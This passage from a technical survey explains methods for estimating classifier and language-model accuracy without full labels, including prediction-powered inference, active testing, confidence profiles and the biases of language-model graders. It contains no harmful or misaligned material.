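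Across 17 pairs of source and target, the bound with Rosenfeld and Garg's loss fell below the true error in 0 pairs with no altered images, 1 with 12.5% altered, 6 with 25% and at least 9 with 50%. With Marchant and colleagues' corrected loss, the counts were 1, 1, 2 and at least 4. They write that their loss had the fewest failures at every level, which doesn't match the count for unaltered data, though a difference of one pair means little. The corrected loss failed in fewer pairs at 25% and 50%, even though the adversary in these results optimized the changes against it.

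However, this robustness comes partly from uninformative bounds. With the corrected loss, the bound was 100% at every level for seven of the 17 pairs, and a bound of 100% can't fail. All of the bound's failures were among the other ten pairs. The bounds for those seven pairs give a user no evidence that a classifier is safe to install.

Critics that use the network's features might be a defense, because altered images may differ from source images in ways that the raw scores do not show. Marchant and colleagues did not include such critics in the adversarial test.

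A more certain protection is to limit how much of the data an adversary can reach. Altering a share $a$ of the target inputs can raise the true error by at most $a$ and lower the critic's disagreement with the classifier by at most $a$. If the bound would have held on the unaltered data, and the search finds the best critic, the true error is at most the computed bound plus $2a$. The gap between ATC's estimate and the true accuracy can also grow by at most $2a$.

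If an adversary controls 1% of the inputs, the correction adds 2 points to the bound, which many users could accept. At 12.5% it adds 25 points, far more than the worst shortfall at that level in Marchant and colleagues' results, about 8 points. The correction also requires knowing $a$, for example from records of which inputs came from trusted sources, because users can't tell from the inputs alone how many have been altered.

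## Adding a small labeled sample

The estimators so far all need an assumption about the shift or the classifier because they use no target labels. If a pathologist labels a random sample of the new hospital's patches, the share that the classifier gets right estimates its accuracy there without such an assumption. This works whether the patches differ because of a new dye, a different mix of patients or a new rule for what counts as tumor.

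The remaining error is sampling error. With true accuracy $a$ and $n$ labels, the standard error of the estimate (its typical distance from the true value) is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. For an accuracy of 80% and 200 labels, this is 2.8 points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 5.5 points in each direction. Halving the interval's width would take 800 labels. The hospital's thousands of unlabeled patches can also make the estimate more precise, without more work for the pathologist.

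### Correcting a label-free score

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small set of measurements with a large set of machine predictions. To apply their method to accuracy, let $c$ be 1 if the classifier is right on an input and 0 if it is wrong. Let $s(x)$ be any label-free score that serves as a guess at $c$. It could be the classifier's confidence, ATC's verdict of right or wrong, agreement with a check model, or a language model's grade, which the next section covers. With $N$ unlabeled target inputs $\tilde x_j$ and $n$ labeled ones $x_i$, the estimate is

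$$\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_{\mathrm{PP}}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}s(\tilde x_j)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(s(x_i)-c_i\big).$$

The first term is the label-free estimate, and the second is its average error on the labeled inputs. Suppose the average confidence is 86% on 10,000 unlabeled patches and 85% on 200 labeled ones. The classifier gets 156 of the labeled patches right, or 78%. Confidence is therefore seven points too high on them, and the corrected estimate is $86-7=79\%$.

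The correction works for any score, as long as both sets of inputs come from the target distribution and nobody fitted the score to the labeled sample. On average, the first term equals the mean of $s$ and the second equals the mean of $s$ minus the accuracy, so their difference is the accuracy. For the crude tissue detector at the hospital with 84% dark patches, the average confidence was 77% under all three explanations of the shift. With labels, the average correction would be +11 points under label shift, 0 under covariate shift and −13 under the new dye, which gives the right accuracy each time.

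Difference of confidences does the same calculation but uses labeled source examples in the second term, so it measures the calibration gap on the source data instead of the shifted data.

### How many labels the score is worth

The two averages are independent, so the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s-c)}{n}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{N}.$$

If $N$ is large, only the first term matters, and the estimate is more precise than the plain average when $s-c$ varies less than $c$ does. With a poor score, it can be less precise. Suppose ATC flags 20 of every 100 patches as mistakes, and the classifier makes 20 mistakes per 100. If 13.6 of the flagged patches are real mistakes on average, the correlation between ATC's predictions and correctness is 0.6, and the standard error with 200 labels falls from the plain average's 2.8 points to 2.5. If only 10.4 are, the correlation is 0.4 and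 the standard error rises to 3.1.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, address this by multiplying the score by a weight $\lambda$:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_{\lambda}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i+\lambda\Big(\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}s(\tilde x_j)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}s(x_i)\Big).$$

A weight of 0 gives the plain average of the labels, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The estimate is right on average for any fixed $\lambda$, and its variance is smallest at

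$$\lambda^*=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(c,s)}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(s)},\qquad\text{where it equals}\qquad \frac{a(1-a)}{n}\Big(1-\frac{\rho^2}{1+n/N}\Big).$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the score and correctness. For 200 labels, 80% accuracy and plentiful unlabeled data, the table gives the standard error and the number of labels needed for the same precision without a score.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Standard error (points) | Equivalent number of labels |
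|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 208 |
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 238 |
| 0.6 | 2.3 | 312 |
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 556 |

With a correlation of 0.6, using the score lowers the standard error as much as 112 extra labels would, provided the unlabeled pool is large. With only 200 unlabeled patches, the standard error would be 2.6 points instead of 2.3.

With a labeled sample, a score is useful if it correlates with correctness, even if its average is wrong. A score that is 20 points too high on every input works as well as one without that bias, because the constant cancels. Being right on average is not enough. The crude detector's confidence is calibrated under covariate shift, but it takes only the values 0.75 and 0.875, and its correlation with correctness is 0.11, so it saves only about 1% of the labels. For a calibrated confidence, the correlation is the standard deviation of the confidence divided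 by that of correctness, so at 80% accuracy a correlation of 0.6 requires confidences with a standard deviation of 0.24.

The evidence from real data comes from estimating scientific quantities rather than model accuracy, but the formula is the same. To show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 labeled images with an image classifier's predictions and 449 without. To show that the Amazon had lost forest, they needed 21 labeled parcels of land with predictions and 35 without. In every application they tried, treating the predictions as measurements gave a confidence interval that missed the true value.

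Survey statisticians have used similar corrections for decades. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch* that the original method is equivalent to the difference estimator from survey sampling, and the tuned version to the generalized regression estimator, which dates from the 1970s.

### Very small samples

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic write that their intervals always improve on those from labels alone, but they prove this only in the limit of many labels. The method is most attractive when labels are scarce, yet the best weight depends on the covariance between score and correctness, which someone with 20 labels has to estimate from those 20.

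Mani and colleagues calculate that if the data are normally distributed and unlabeled inputs are unlimited, tuning beats the plain average only when the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$ in absolute value, where $n$ is the number of labels. This threshold is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.07 for 200. If the score is useless, tuning makes the estimate worse at every sample size, though by less as labels are added.

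Using the same labels to choose the weight and compute the estimate also introduces a small bias and makes the interval too narrow. The usual variance formula treats the chosen weight as fixed, so the interval is narrower than the one from labels alone even when the estimate is less precise. On protein data with a correlation of 0.81, intervals computed this way with 20 labels contained the true value only 87% of the time.

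Mani and colleagues recommend cross-fitting, which splits the labels into halves, chooses a weight on each half, applies it to the other half and averages the two results. The estimate is then right on average, and on the protein data its intervals contained the true value about as often as those from labels alone. But each weight is based on only $n/2$ labels, which raises the minimum correlation needed for cross-fitting to help on bell-curve data to $1/\sqrt{n/2-2}$, or 0.35 for 20 labels. The formula is a rough guide for other data. By this formula, cross-fitting should help on the protein data with about 8 or more labels, but in the experiment it helped only with 20 or more.

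Another option is to choose the weight using the labeled source data. The estimate is still right on average, because the weight doesn't depend on the target labels. But if the shift has changed how well the score tracks correctness, the weight will be too high or too low, and the estimate will be less precise. With 200 labels, the way the weight is chosen makes little difference. For a correlation of 0.6 between score and correctness, the bell-curve formula gives a standard error of 2.3 percentage points with or without cross-fitting.

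### Choosing which inputs to label

Random sampling uses many labels on patches that the classifier almost certainly gets right. Stratified sampling divides the unlabeled pool into groups, for example by confidence, and draws a random sample from each. The estimate weights each group's accuracy by the group's share of the pool. Suppose 60% of patches have high confidence, and the classifier is right on 95% of them and 57.5% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is then 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 57.5% = 80%.

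Dividing 200 labels in proportion to group size gives a standard error of 2.5 points, while labeling 80 examples from the high-confidence group and 120 from the rest gives 2.3. The best division depends on the accuracy in each group, which can be guessed from source data. A wrong guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) choose inputs to label one at a time, with unequal probabilities. Ideally, an input's probability would be proportional to its loss, which for estimating accuracy means labeling only the classifier's mistakes. Those aren't known in advance, so the researchers train a second model, called a surrogate, to predict the labels. They select each input with probability proportional to the surrogate's estimate of the chance that the classifier is wrong on it, and can retrain the surrogate as new labels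 arrive.

Choosing inputs this way biases a simple average. In the stratified example, 72.5% of the 200 labeled predictions would be correct, although the classifier's accuracy is 80%. Kossen and colleagues remove the bias with weights from earlier work by Farquhar and others. If $u_m$ is the probability with which the $m$-th input was drawn from those still unlabeled, and $\ell_m$ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the estimated error is

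$$\frac1n\sum_{m=1}^{n}v_m\ell_m,\qquad v_m=1+\frac{N-n}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,u_m}-1\right).$$

If every remaining input is equally likely to be selected, $u_m=1/(N-m+1)$ and all the weights are 1. An input more likely than that to be selected gets a weight below 1. With ideal probabilities, one label is enough to estimate the error exactly. If 20 of 100 predictions are wrong and each of those 20 inputs has a 1-in-20 chance of being selected, the one labeled input has a weight of $1/(100\times0.05)=0.2$, so the estimated error is 20%.

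For networks trained on the full training sets, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), and about half as many on CIFAR-100. Most of these tests estimated average loss, but the savings were similar when estimating accuracy on CIFAR-10.

When Kossen and colleagues used a network trained on only 250 Fashion-MNIST images as its own surrogate, choosing test inputs by its uncertainty, the estimates were worse than with random sampling. A random forest, though a much simpler model, was the best surrogate for that network because it made different mistakes.

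Confident mistakes are the main danger. Suppose one patch in a pool of 10,000 has a tenth of the chance it would have under random sampling. If it is among the 200 patches labeled and the classifier gets it wrong, it counts almost ten times and raises the estimated error by about five points. The estimate is still right on average, but a single result can be far off. Kossen and colleagues set a minimum probability to limit such weights. Their tests also used ordinary test sets, and confident mistakes may well be more common after a shift. Weighting the score's errors $s-c$ instead of the classifier's mistakes would combine active selection with the prediction-powered correction. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) studies this combination.

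### Models of the scores

Another way to use few labels is to model how the classifier's scores are distributed within each class. If tumor and normal patches produce two overlapping humps of scores, we can estimate the shape and size of each hump from thousands of unlabeled patches and use a few labels to tell which hump belongs to which class. *Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration* (Welinder, Welling and Perona, 2012) uses a model of this kind and reports accurate estimates from as few as 10 labels. Ten labels alone would give a standard error of 12.6 percentage points at 80% accuracy, so nearly all the information comes from the unlabeled data and the score model's assumptions.

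Several classifiers provide more information than one. In an earlier example, the agreements among three detectors were consistent with two sets of accuracies, one high and one low. Ten labels would almost always show which set is right. In *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) fit one model jointly to the true labels and the scores of all the classifiers. They prove that the estimation error falls as the number of classifiers and the amount of unlabeled data grow.

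In their experiments, the error was 5.1 times smaller than with the labels alone and 2.4 times smaller than with the next best method. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so reducing the error 5.1 times by labeling more inputs would take about 26 times as many labels.

Unlike the prediction-powered estimate, these methods rely on a correct model of the scores. Suppose half the patches contain tumor, and a new dye gives a third of those the same scores as normal patches. The model would count them as normal and estimate an accuracy near 100%, although the classifier misses all of them, so its accuracy is at most 83%. Ten labels would include one or two of these patches, too few to outweigh thousands of unlabeled patches in the fit. The prediction-powered estimate from the same ten labels would be very imprecise, but correct on average.

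### Testing a label-free estimate

A hospital may prefer to keep its label-free estimate and use labels only to check it. The check compares the estimate with the accuracy on a random labeled sample and rejects the estimate if it falls outside the sample's 95% interval. To reject an estimate that is off by $d$ with a probability of 80%, the sample needs about

$$n=\frac{7.85\,a(1-a)}{d^2}$$

labels, where 7.85 is the square of $1.96+0.84$, the bell-curve values for 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detection. If the estimate is an average of scores, the hospital can instead test whether the score's average error on the labeled inputs is zero. When the best weight is 1 and the correlation is 0.6, this takes 36% fewer labels. The table assumes a true accuracy of 80%.

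| Error of the estimate (points) | Labels needed | Labels needed, using the score | Chance that 200 labels expose it | Same, using the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,400 | 890 | 19% | 26% |
| 5 | 500 | 320 | 42% | 60% |
| 10 | 125 | 80 | 94% | 99% |

A sample of 125 labels is enough to detect the large errors that label-free estimators make on new subtypes, but not to confirm that an estimate is accurate to within a few points. Even an estimate that passes a check with 200 labels could easily be off by five points. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) includes an R package for such calculations.

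Labels can also help us choose between assumptions that we can't distinguish using unlabeled data. For the crude detector, the estimated accuracy was 88% assuming label shift and 77% assuming covariate shift. If the true accuracy is 77%, about 115 labels give an 80% chance of ruling out 88%.

### When the labeled sample is biased or old

All of these calculations require each target input to have had a known, nonzero chance of being labeled. Suppose pathologists skip the 10% of patches that they find ambiguous, and the classifier is right on half of those and on 83.3% of the others. Its accuracy is 80%, but estimates from the labeled patches will center on 83.3%, and a larger sample only narrows the interval around that wrong value. If the hospital records how many patches the pathologists skipped, it can still calculate that the accuracy is between 75% (if the classifier is wrong on all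 of them) and 85% (if it is right on all of them).

The labels also need to be independent, but patches from one slide share a patient and a stain, and the fifth hospital in *WILDS* contributed only ten slides. If 200 labeled patches come from ten slides in equal numbers and the correlation between correct predictions on the same slide is 0.05, the standard error rises from 2.8 points to 3.9, about what 100 independent labels would give. Labeling fewer patches per slide on more slides would help more than labeling additional patches on the same ten.

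When the labels are old, the prediction-powered estimate is the same as difference of confidences with the old labeled data as the source. For the Telegram classifier from the section on confidence, the estimate from January's labels was 18 points too high by May. The table shows the formula's estimates when the labels are only one month old, ignoring sampling error.

| Month | True accuracy (%) | Estimate with the previous month's labels (%) |
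|---|---|---|
| February | 76.0 | 84.6 |
| March | 72.5 | 74.5 |
| April | 69.1 | 73.0 |
| May | 65.4 | 69.1 |

With labels from April, the estimate for May is only 4 points too high. The correction removes the bias at the time the labels were made, so the remaining error is the change in the calibration gap since then. The delay before labels arrive therefore matters for a deployed system, as a later section discusses.

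Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to labels from a different distribution, but this again requires assumptions about the shift. Under covariate shift, they weight the labeled examples as in importance weighting, and the user must know the weights. Under label shift, they apply the confusion-matrix method described earlier to the old labels. They tested the label shift version by counting plankton in underwater images from 2014, using labels from 2013 and a network trained on data up to 2012. Its interval contained the true count, while the interval from counting the network's predictions directly did not. The main change between the two years was in how common plankton were relative to other particles, as label shift assumes. If the plankton had looked different in 2014, the 2013 confusion matrix would have been wrong, and no one could have detected the error from the 2013 labels.

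## Estimating language model accuracy on new tasks and prompts

The estimators in earlier sections start from a classifier with a fixed list of classes and a labeled validation set like its training data. A language model often comes with neither. Someone can write a prompt, meaning the instructions and examples that the model receives with each input, and have it sort legal complaints or answer questions about drug interactions without any training for that task. There is then no validation set from which to take ATC's threshold or a calibration gap. (The agreement line can still work once developers fine-tune several copies of a model on labeled task data, provided that each copy starts from a different random head.)

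Language models often answer in free text, so any method that counts agreements needs a rule for when two answers match. An exact comparison counts "16:00" and "4 pm" as a disagreement, while a rule based on shared words treats "safe with alcohol" and "not safe with alcohol" as nearly the same answer. Accuracy also depends on the prompt, so an estimate made for one wording may not hold for another.

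Researchers replace the missing source data with labeled examples from other tasks, the model's behavior on unlabeled inputs, a written description of the task, or other models' answers.

### Confidence profiles from other tasks

Fu, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data*, learn how confidence relates to accuracy from tasks that already have labels:

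1. Run the model on each labeled task with many different prompts and record its confidence on every input. For multiple-choice questions, this is the probability of the chosen option divided by the total for all options. For free-text answers, it is the negative log-probability of the whole answer.
2. Sort the confidences for each task and prompt, and keep 20 or 100 evenly spaced values. This list is the confidence profile.
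3. Train a small predictor that takes a profile and returns the model's accuracy.
4. Compute the profile on the new task's unlabeled inputs and give it to the predictor.

The experiments covered four models with 6.7 to 13 billion parameters on 91 datasets. The table gives the average error in percentage points for some of the multiple-choice settings. MMLU is a collection of four-option exam questions. The predictor is XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees.

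| Model and tasks | Model's mean accuracy (%) | Guessing the mean accuracy on other tasks | Average confidence | ATC | Trained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B, MMLU | 26.7 | 3.5 | 8.4 | 24.5 | 3.8 |
| OPT-13B, mixed tasks | 33.7 | 11.5 | 7.1 | 29.4 | 2.5 |
| LLaMA-13B, MMLU | 45.5 | 9.9 | 5.1 | 20.5 | 5.0 |
| LLaMA-13B, mixed tasks | 50.3 | 11.4 | 8.6 | 24.1 | 11.5 |

The small errors in the first row are weak evidence for the method, because OPT-6.7B scored close to the 25% expected from random guessing, so its accuracy hardly varied between subjects. The second row is better evidence, because accuracy varied widely between those tasks and the predictor's error was less than a quarter of the error from guessing the mean. In the last row, however, the predictor did worse than average confidence and no better than guessing the mean.

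Over all 12 combinations of model and task collection, XGBoost's average error was 5.9 points. Fu and colleagues estimate that their method is, on average, about as accurate as using 40 labels per task. ATC did badly everywhere, with errors of 20 to 38 points. Fu and colleagues had to take its threshold from other tasks, which probably failed because the confidence level above which a model is usually right differs too much between tasks.

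The predictor was also trained and tested on tasks from the same collection, such as different MMLU subjects. A company's own task may resemble none of the labeled tasks. Fu and colleagues also left out instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests, partly because that training might harm calibration. Most models people use today are instruction-tuned.

The method was much less useful for choosing a prompt. On average, the prompt it picked achieved only 15.6% of the improvement that the best available prompt offered over the average one. In five of the 12 settings, the prompt it picked was no better than the average prompt.

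### Repeated answers

A user can also run the model on each question several times and measure how often its answers match. If the frequencies of the answers are calibrated, two runs agree on average as often as a single run is right, as in Kirsch and Gal's proof.

Repeated runs can detect a model's uncertainty but, like confidence, they miss errors when the model gives the same wrong answer in every run.

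*Evaluating LLMs Without Oracle Feedback* (2025) studies language models that label texts, for example by a customer's intent. It classes each label as consistent or inconsistent by comparing it with a student model's label or with the model's own other outputs. Consistent labels were much more accurate, and the ratio of consistent to inconsistent labels correlated strongly with accuracy. The paper proposes using this ratio to choose between models, but tests this on only four, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

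Comparing answers from repeated runs has an advantage over token probabilities for reasoning models, which write long intermediate steps before they answer, because the probability of the final answer depends on those steps. Suppose a model picks the right method half the time and the same wrong method the other half, and each method leads to a definite answer. The probability of the final answer is close to 100% in every run, although the model's accuracy is 50%. Two complete runs agree half the time, which matches the accuracy.

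### The spread of predictions on unlabeled rows

Language models can also make predictions from tables, such as whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. In such tasks, people with identical records can have different outcomes. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) looked for signals that would predict which of these tasks a model does well.

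They converted up to 1,000 rows from each of 31 datasets into text and asked the model a yes-or-no question about each row. The risk score was the probability the model gave to "yes". They created 285 more tasks by hiding another column and asking the model to predict it, for a total of 316. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen negative one. AUC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ordering.

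The median AUC was 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.71 for Llama-3.1-8B, but on some tasks the models did worse than chance and on others they exceeded 0.9. The signals differed greatly in how well they predicted this:

- The standard deviation of the risk scores was the best simple signal for all four models they tested. Across the 31 original tasks, its squared correlation with AUC was 0.605 for GPT-4o and 0.270 for Llama.
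- Asking the model to rate its own ability from a description of the task gave some information for GPT-4o and none for the smaller models.
- The model's AUC at predicting other columns of the same table was a poor guide for every model. For GPT-4o-mini, only 19% of the variation in AUC was between datasets, and the rest was between tasks on the same dataset.

A low standard deviation shows that the model gives nearly every row the same score, which is a common way to fail. For GPT-4o-mini, tasks with a standard deviation of at least 0.4 had an average AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.72 for all tasks. A standard deviation of 0.4 is large; a model would reach it by giving half the rows a score of 0.1 and the other half 0.9. Ren and colleagues also trained a predictor on the full distribution of scores, much as Fu and colleagues had done, and it extracted some further information.

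AUC measures only the order of the scores, so a high AUC doesn't imply high accuracy. If a model gives every positive case a score of 0.9 and every negative case 0.6, its AUC is 1. But it answers "yes" every time, so if 30% of cases are positive, its accuracy is 30%. The example is extreme, but Ren and colleagues found that on many tasks the risk scores were consistently too high or too low. Average confidence would be a poor estimate of accuracy on those tasks, even where AUC is high. Ren and colleagues recommend using the spread of scores to decide which tasks to try first, and checking accuracy on labeled data before any consequential use.

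### Forecasts from a description or a prompt

One way to forecast a model's accuracy uses no test inputs. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, gave language models a written description of a test and asked what score GPT-4 or GPT-4o had achieved on it. They collected 2,290 pairs of descriptions and scores from research papers. The descriptions covered the task, how the data were collected, the prompting method and hints about difficulty, but not the name of the dataset or any results.

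| Forecaster | Average error, 2023–2024 results (points) | Average error, 2025 results (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of all tests | 21.4 | 23.0 |
| Most similar descriptions | 19.9 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5 | 14.7 | 14.8 |

An error of nearly 15 points is too large to rely on when deciding whether to use a model. GPT-5 might have recalled published results, but its error was almost the same on results from 2025, including some from papers published after its training data ended. Seven doctoral students made 140 forecasts from the same descriptions and were off by 19.6 points, more than GPT-5 was on the same items.

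Forecasts of which score would be higher were more useful. When two results came from the same paper and differed only in the subset of the test, GPT-5 picked the higher score far more often than chance, and more reliably when the gap was larger. These forecasts could help a researcher find the parts of a planned test where a model is likely to do poorly. Forecasts for a new task may be worse, though, because Park and colleagues took their descriptions from finished papers, which probably describe a test more fully than someone still planning it could.

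A prompt's wording can also help predict a model's accuracy. Motger, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features*, studied one task, deciding whether a software requirement describes a function or a quality such as speed. They took 100 pairs of definitions for the two classes and had a language model rewrite each pair 90 times, aiming to change one grammatical property at a time. They ran all 9,000 prompts on 625 labeled requirements with five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

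A predictor given 124 measurements of each prompt's language explained 38% to 42% of the variation in performance. Its typical error in predicting the F1 score was 5.7 points, compared with about 7.5 for always guessing the average. Prompts with many noun compounds, long words and long chains joined by "and" did worse, and vocabulary variety made no difference.

This result is weaker evidence about new tasks than it appears. Motger and colleagues balanced the training and test prompts by type of rewriting, not by original pair, so rewrites of the same definitions almost certainly appear in both. The predictor may therefore work partly by recognizing good original definitions. It also learned from thousands of prompts already scored on labeled data, so a user would need labels to train one for a new task.

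In the experiments by Fu, Ren, Motger and their colleagues, models give one short answer per input, without long reasoning. The results therefore provide no direct evidence about agents, models that carry out a task over many steps. An agent's output may be edited files or a completed booking, so comparing two runs would require a rule for when two outcomes are equivalent.

### Other models as an answer key

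If several language models do a task well, their answers could replace labels. One could treat the majority answer as correct, or have one strong model grade the others' answers. If the models' errors were independent, the formula for three classifiers from the section on disagreement would give each model's accuracy from their agreement rates alone.

For multiple-choice questions, the effect of a grader's own mistakes is easy to calculate. Suppose the grader marks an answer as right whenever it would have chosen the same option. It wrongly accepts an answer when both models make the same mistake, and wrongly rejects one when only the grader is mistaken. The error in the estimated accuracy is therefore

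$$\text{graded accuracy}-\text{true accuracy}=P(\text{both wrong, same answer})-P(\text{only the grader wrong}).$$

The table shows an invented example in which the grader is right on 80% of questions. When both models are wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. All entries are percentages of the questions.

| Evaluated model | True accuracy | Both wrong | Both wrong, same answer | Only the grader wrong | Graded accuracy |
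|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker than the grader | 60 | 15 | 9.0 | 5 | 64.0 |
| Stronger than the grader | 90 | 7 | 4.2 | 13 | 81.2 |

The grader scores the weak model too high and the strong one too low, so a true gap of 30 points shrinks to 17. No model can score above 80% plus the share of questions on which it gives the same wrong answer as the grader.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real data by using the most accurate model from each company to grade the others. This method overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, often most strongly for models from the grader's own company, and underestimated the accuracy of stronger ones.

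The 60% in the example also comes from Kim and colleagues. On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often when both were wrong. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and design.

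Some of the overlap in errors among accurate models may come from mistakes in the tests' answer keys. If the official answer to a question is wrong, every model that gives the right answer appears to make the same mistake, and such questions make up a larger share of a good model's errors. This would make shared errors look more common than they are, but it can't explain why weak models also make the same errors far more often than chance would predict.

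Shared errors also limit how useful a majority vote is. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. If someone used that vote as the answer key, a model that always followed the majority would score 100%, and the best model could score at most 93.8%. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 of more than 12,000 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On some of them, every model gave the same wrong answer.

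### Graders of free text

Multiple-choice tests have a ready-made matching rule. For free text, the grader usually reads the answer and decides whether it is right, so its judgment can depend on more than whether it would have given the same answer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether graders favor models that resemble them. They first defined a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy, since two good models agree often simply because both are right:

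$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}}-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models choose the same option, and $c_{\mathrm{exp}}$ is what that probability would be if their errors were independent. Two models that are each 80% accurate on four-option questions would agree on $0.8^2+0.2^2/3=65.3\%$ of questions by chance. If they agree on 75%, the similarity is $(0.75-0.653)/(1-0.653)=0.28$. Measuring $c_{\mathrm{obs}}$ requires no labels, but $c_{\mathrm{exp}}$ depends on the models' accuracies, so a user without labels can't compute the similarity exactly.

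In one study, 39 models answered 8,707 difficult questions, once with answer options and once without. The researchers used the answers with options to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each grader. Nine graders then marked the free-text answers without seeing the correct ones. They gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation was legitimate, because accurate models resemble good graders. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the grader.

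The bias can reverse a ranking. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the questions with options, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was 41% and Llama-3.1-70B's was 51%. Both scores were far too high, so this grader would also have estimated absolute accuracy poorly. Excluding the grader from a ranking, as several public rankings do, doesn't remove this bias. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

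Agreement among graders is not a safe check either. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) finds that, across 32 models, graders tended to agree less about the models they scored higher (correlation −0.51). Agreement averaged 0.81 for base models, which have no instruction tuning, but was 0.62 for the top-ranked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Graders seem least dependable on the strongest models, where their verdicts would be most useful.

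A language model's judgments can still be useful for ranking quite different systems. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) compared 11 search systems using a language model's judgments of which documents were relevant to a search. These judgments ordered pairs of systems the same way as human labels in up to 91% of cases on general and financial questions, and in 76% to 84% on a specialized biomedical collection. For one standard measure of search quality, 20 of the 27 mismatches fell within the uncertainty of the human labels.

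### Correcting a grader with human labels

A grader's verdict can serve as the score in the prediction-powered formula from the previous section. *PRECISE* (2026) and *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) apply the formula this way to search results. The second paper estimates how many of the first four results for a query are relevant. The grader gives each result a probability of being relevant, and these are summed, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 count as 2.2 relevant results out of four, or 55%. In one test on product searches, people labeled 30 queries and the grader judged 60,000. The grader's estimates alone were biased, and the 30 labeled queries were used to measure and subtract that bias.

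The number of human labels still limits precision. If the share of relevant results has a standard deviation of 30 points between queries, 30 labeled queries alone give a standard error of 5.5 points. Adding queries judged by a grader whose scores have a correlation of 0.6 with human labels reduces the error only to 4.4 points, however many are added.

The correction also has to be measured separately for each evaluated model. In the example above, the grader's estimate was 4 points too high for the weaker model and 8.8 points too low for the stronger one. Adding the average correction of 2.4 points to both would leave the weaker model's estimate 6.4 points too high and the stronger model's 6.4 points too low. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend calibrating each pair of model and grader against true labels, which multiplies the number of labels needed to compare many models that give different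 answers.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, try to correct individual verdicts instead. Their graders choose the better of two responses, and people have confirmed the better response for only some of the pairs. The method has four steps:

1. Convert each response into a list of numbers with a reward model, a network trained on human preferences.
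2. Subtract the numbers for the losing response from those for the winner, which gives a direction of improvement for each pair.
3. Match the directions from unconfirmed verdicts to those from human-confirmed preferences with optimal transport, leaving a share of the verdicts unmatched. The share comes from how often the grader agrees with people on held-out pairs.
4. Reverse the verdicts that match poorly.

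The results depended on the grader. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as the grader, agreement with human preferences rose on all six types of question, by 8 to 26 points. With a Qwen model of the same size, it rose by 1.5 to 6.9 points on four types and fell by less than a point on two. With Llemma, a model specialized in mathematics, agreement fell from 64% to 52% on one type with 172 examples.

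The largest gain is less impressive than it looks because Mistral agreed with people only 37.6% of the time on that type of question. Zhang and colleagues exclude ties, so reversing all its verdicts would have raised agreement to 62.4%, close to the 63.5% their method reached. The reward model had also already learned from human preferences, so part of the improvement may come from it rather than from the confirmed examples.

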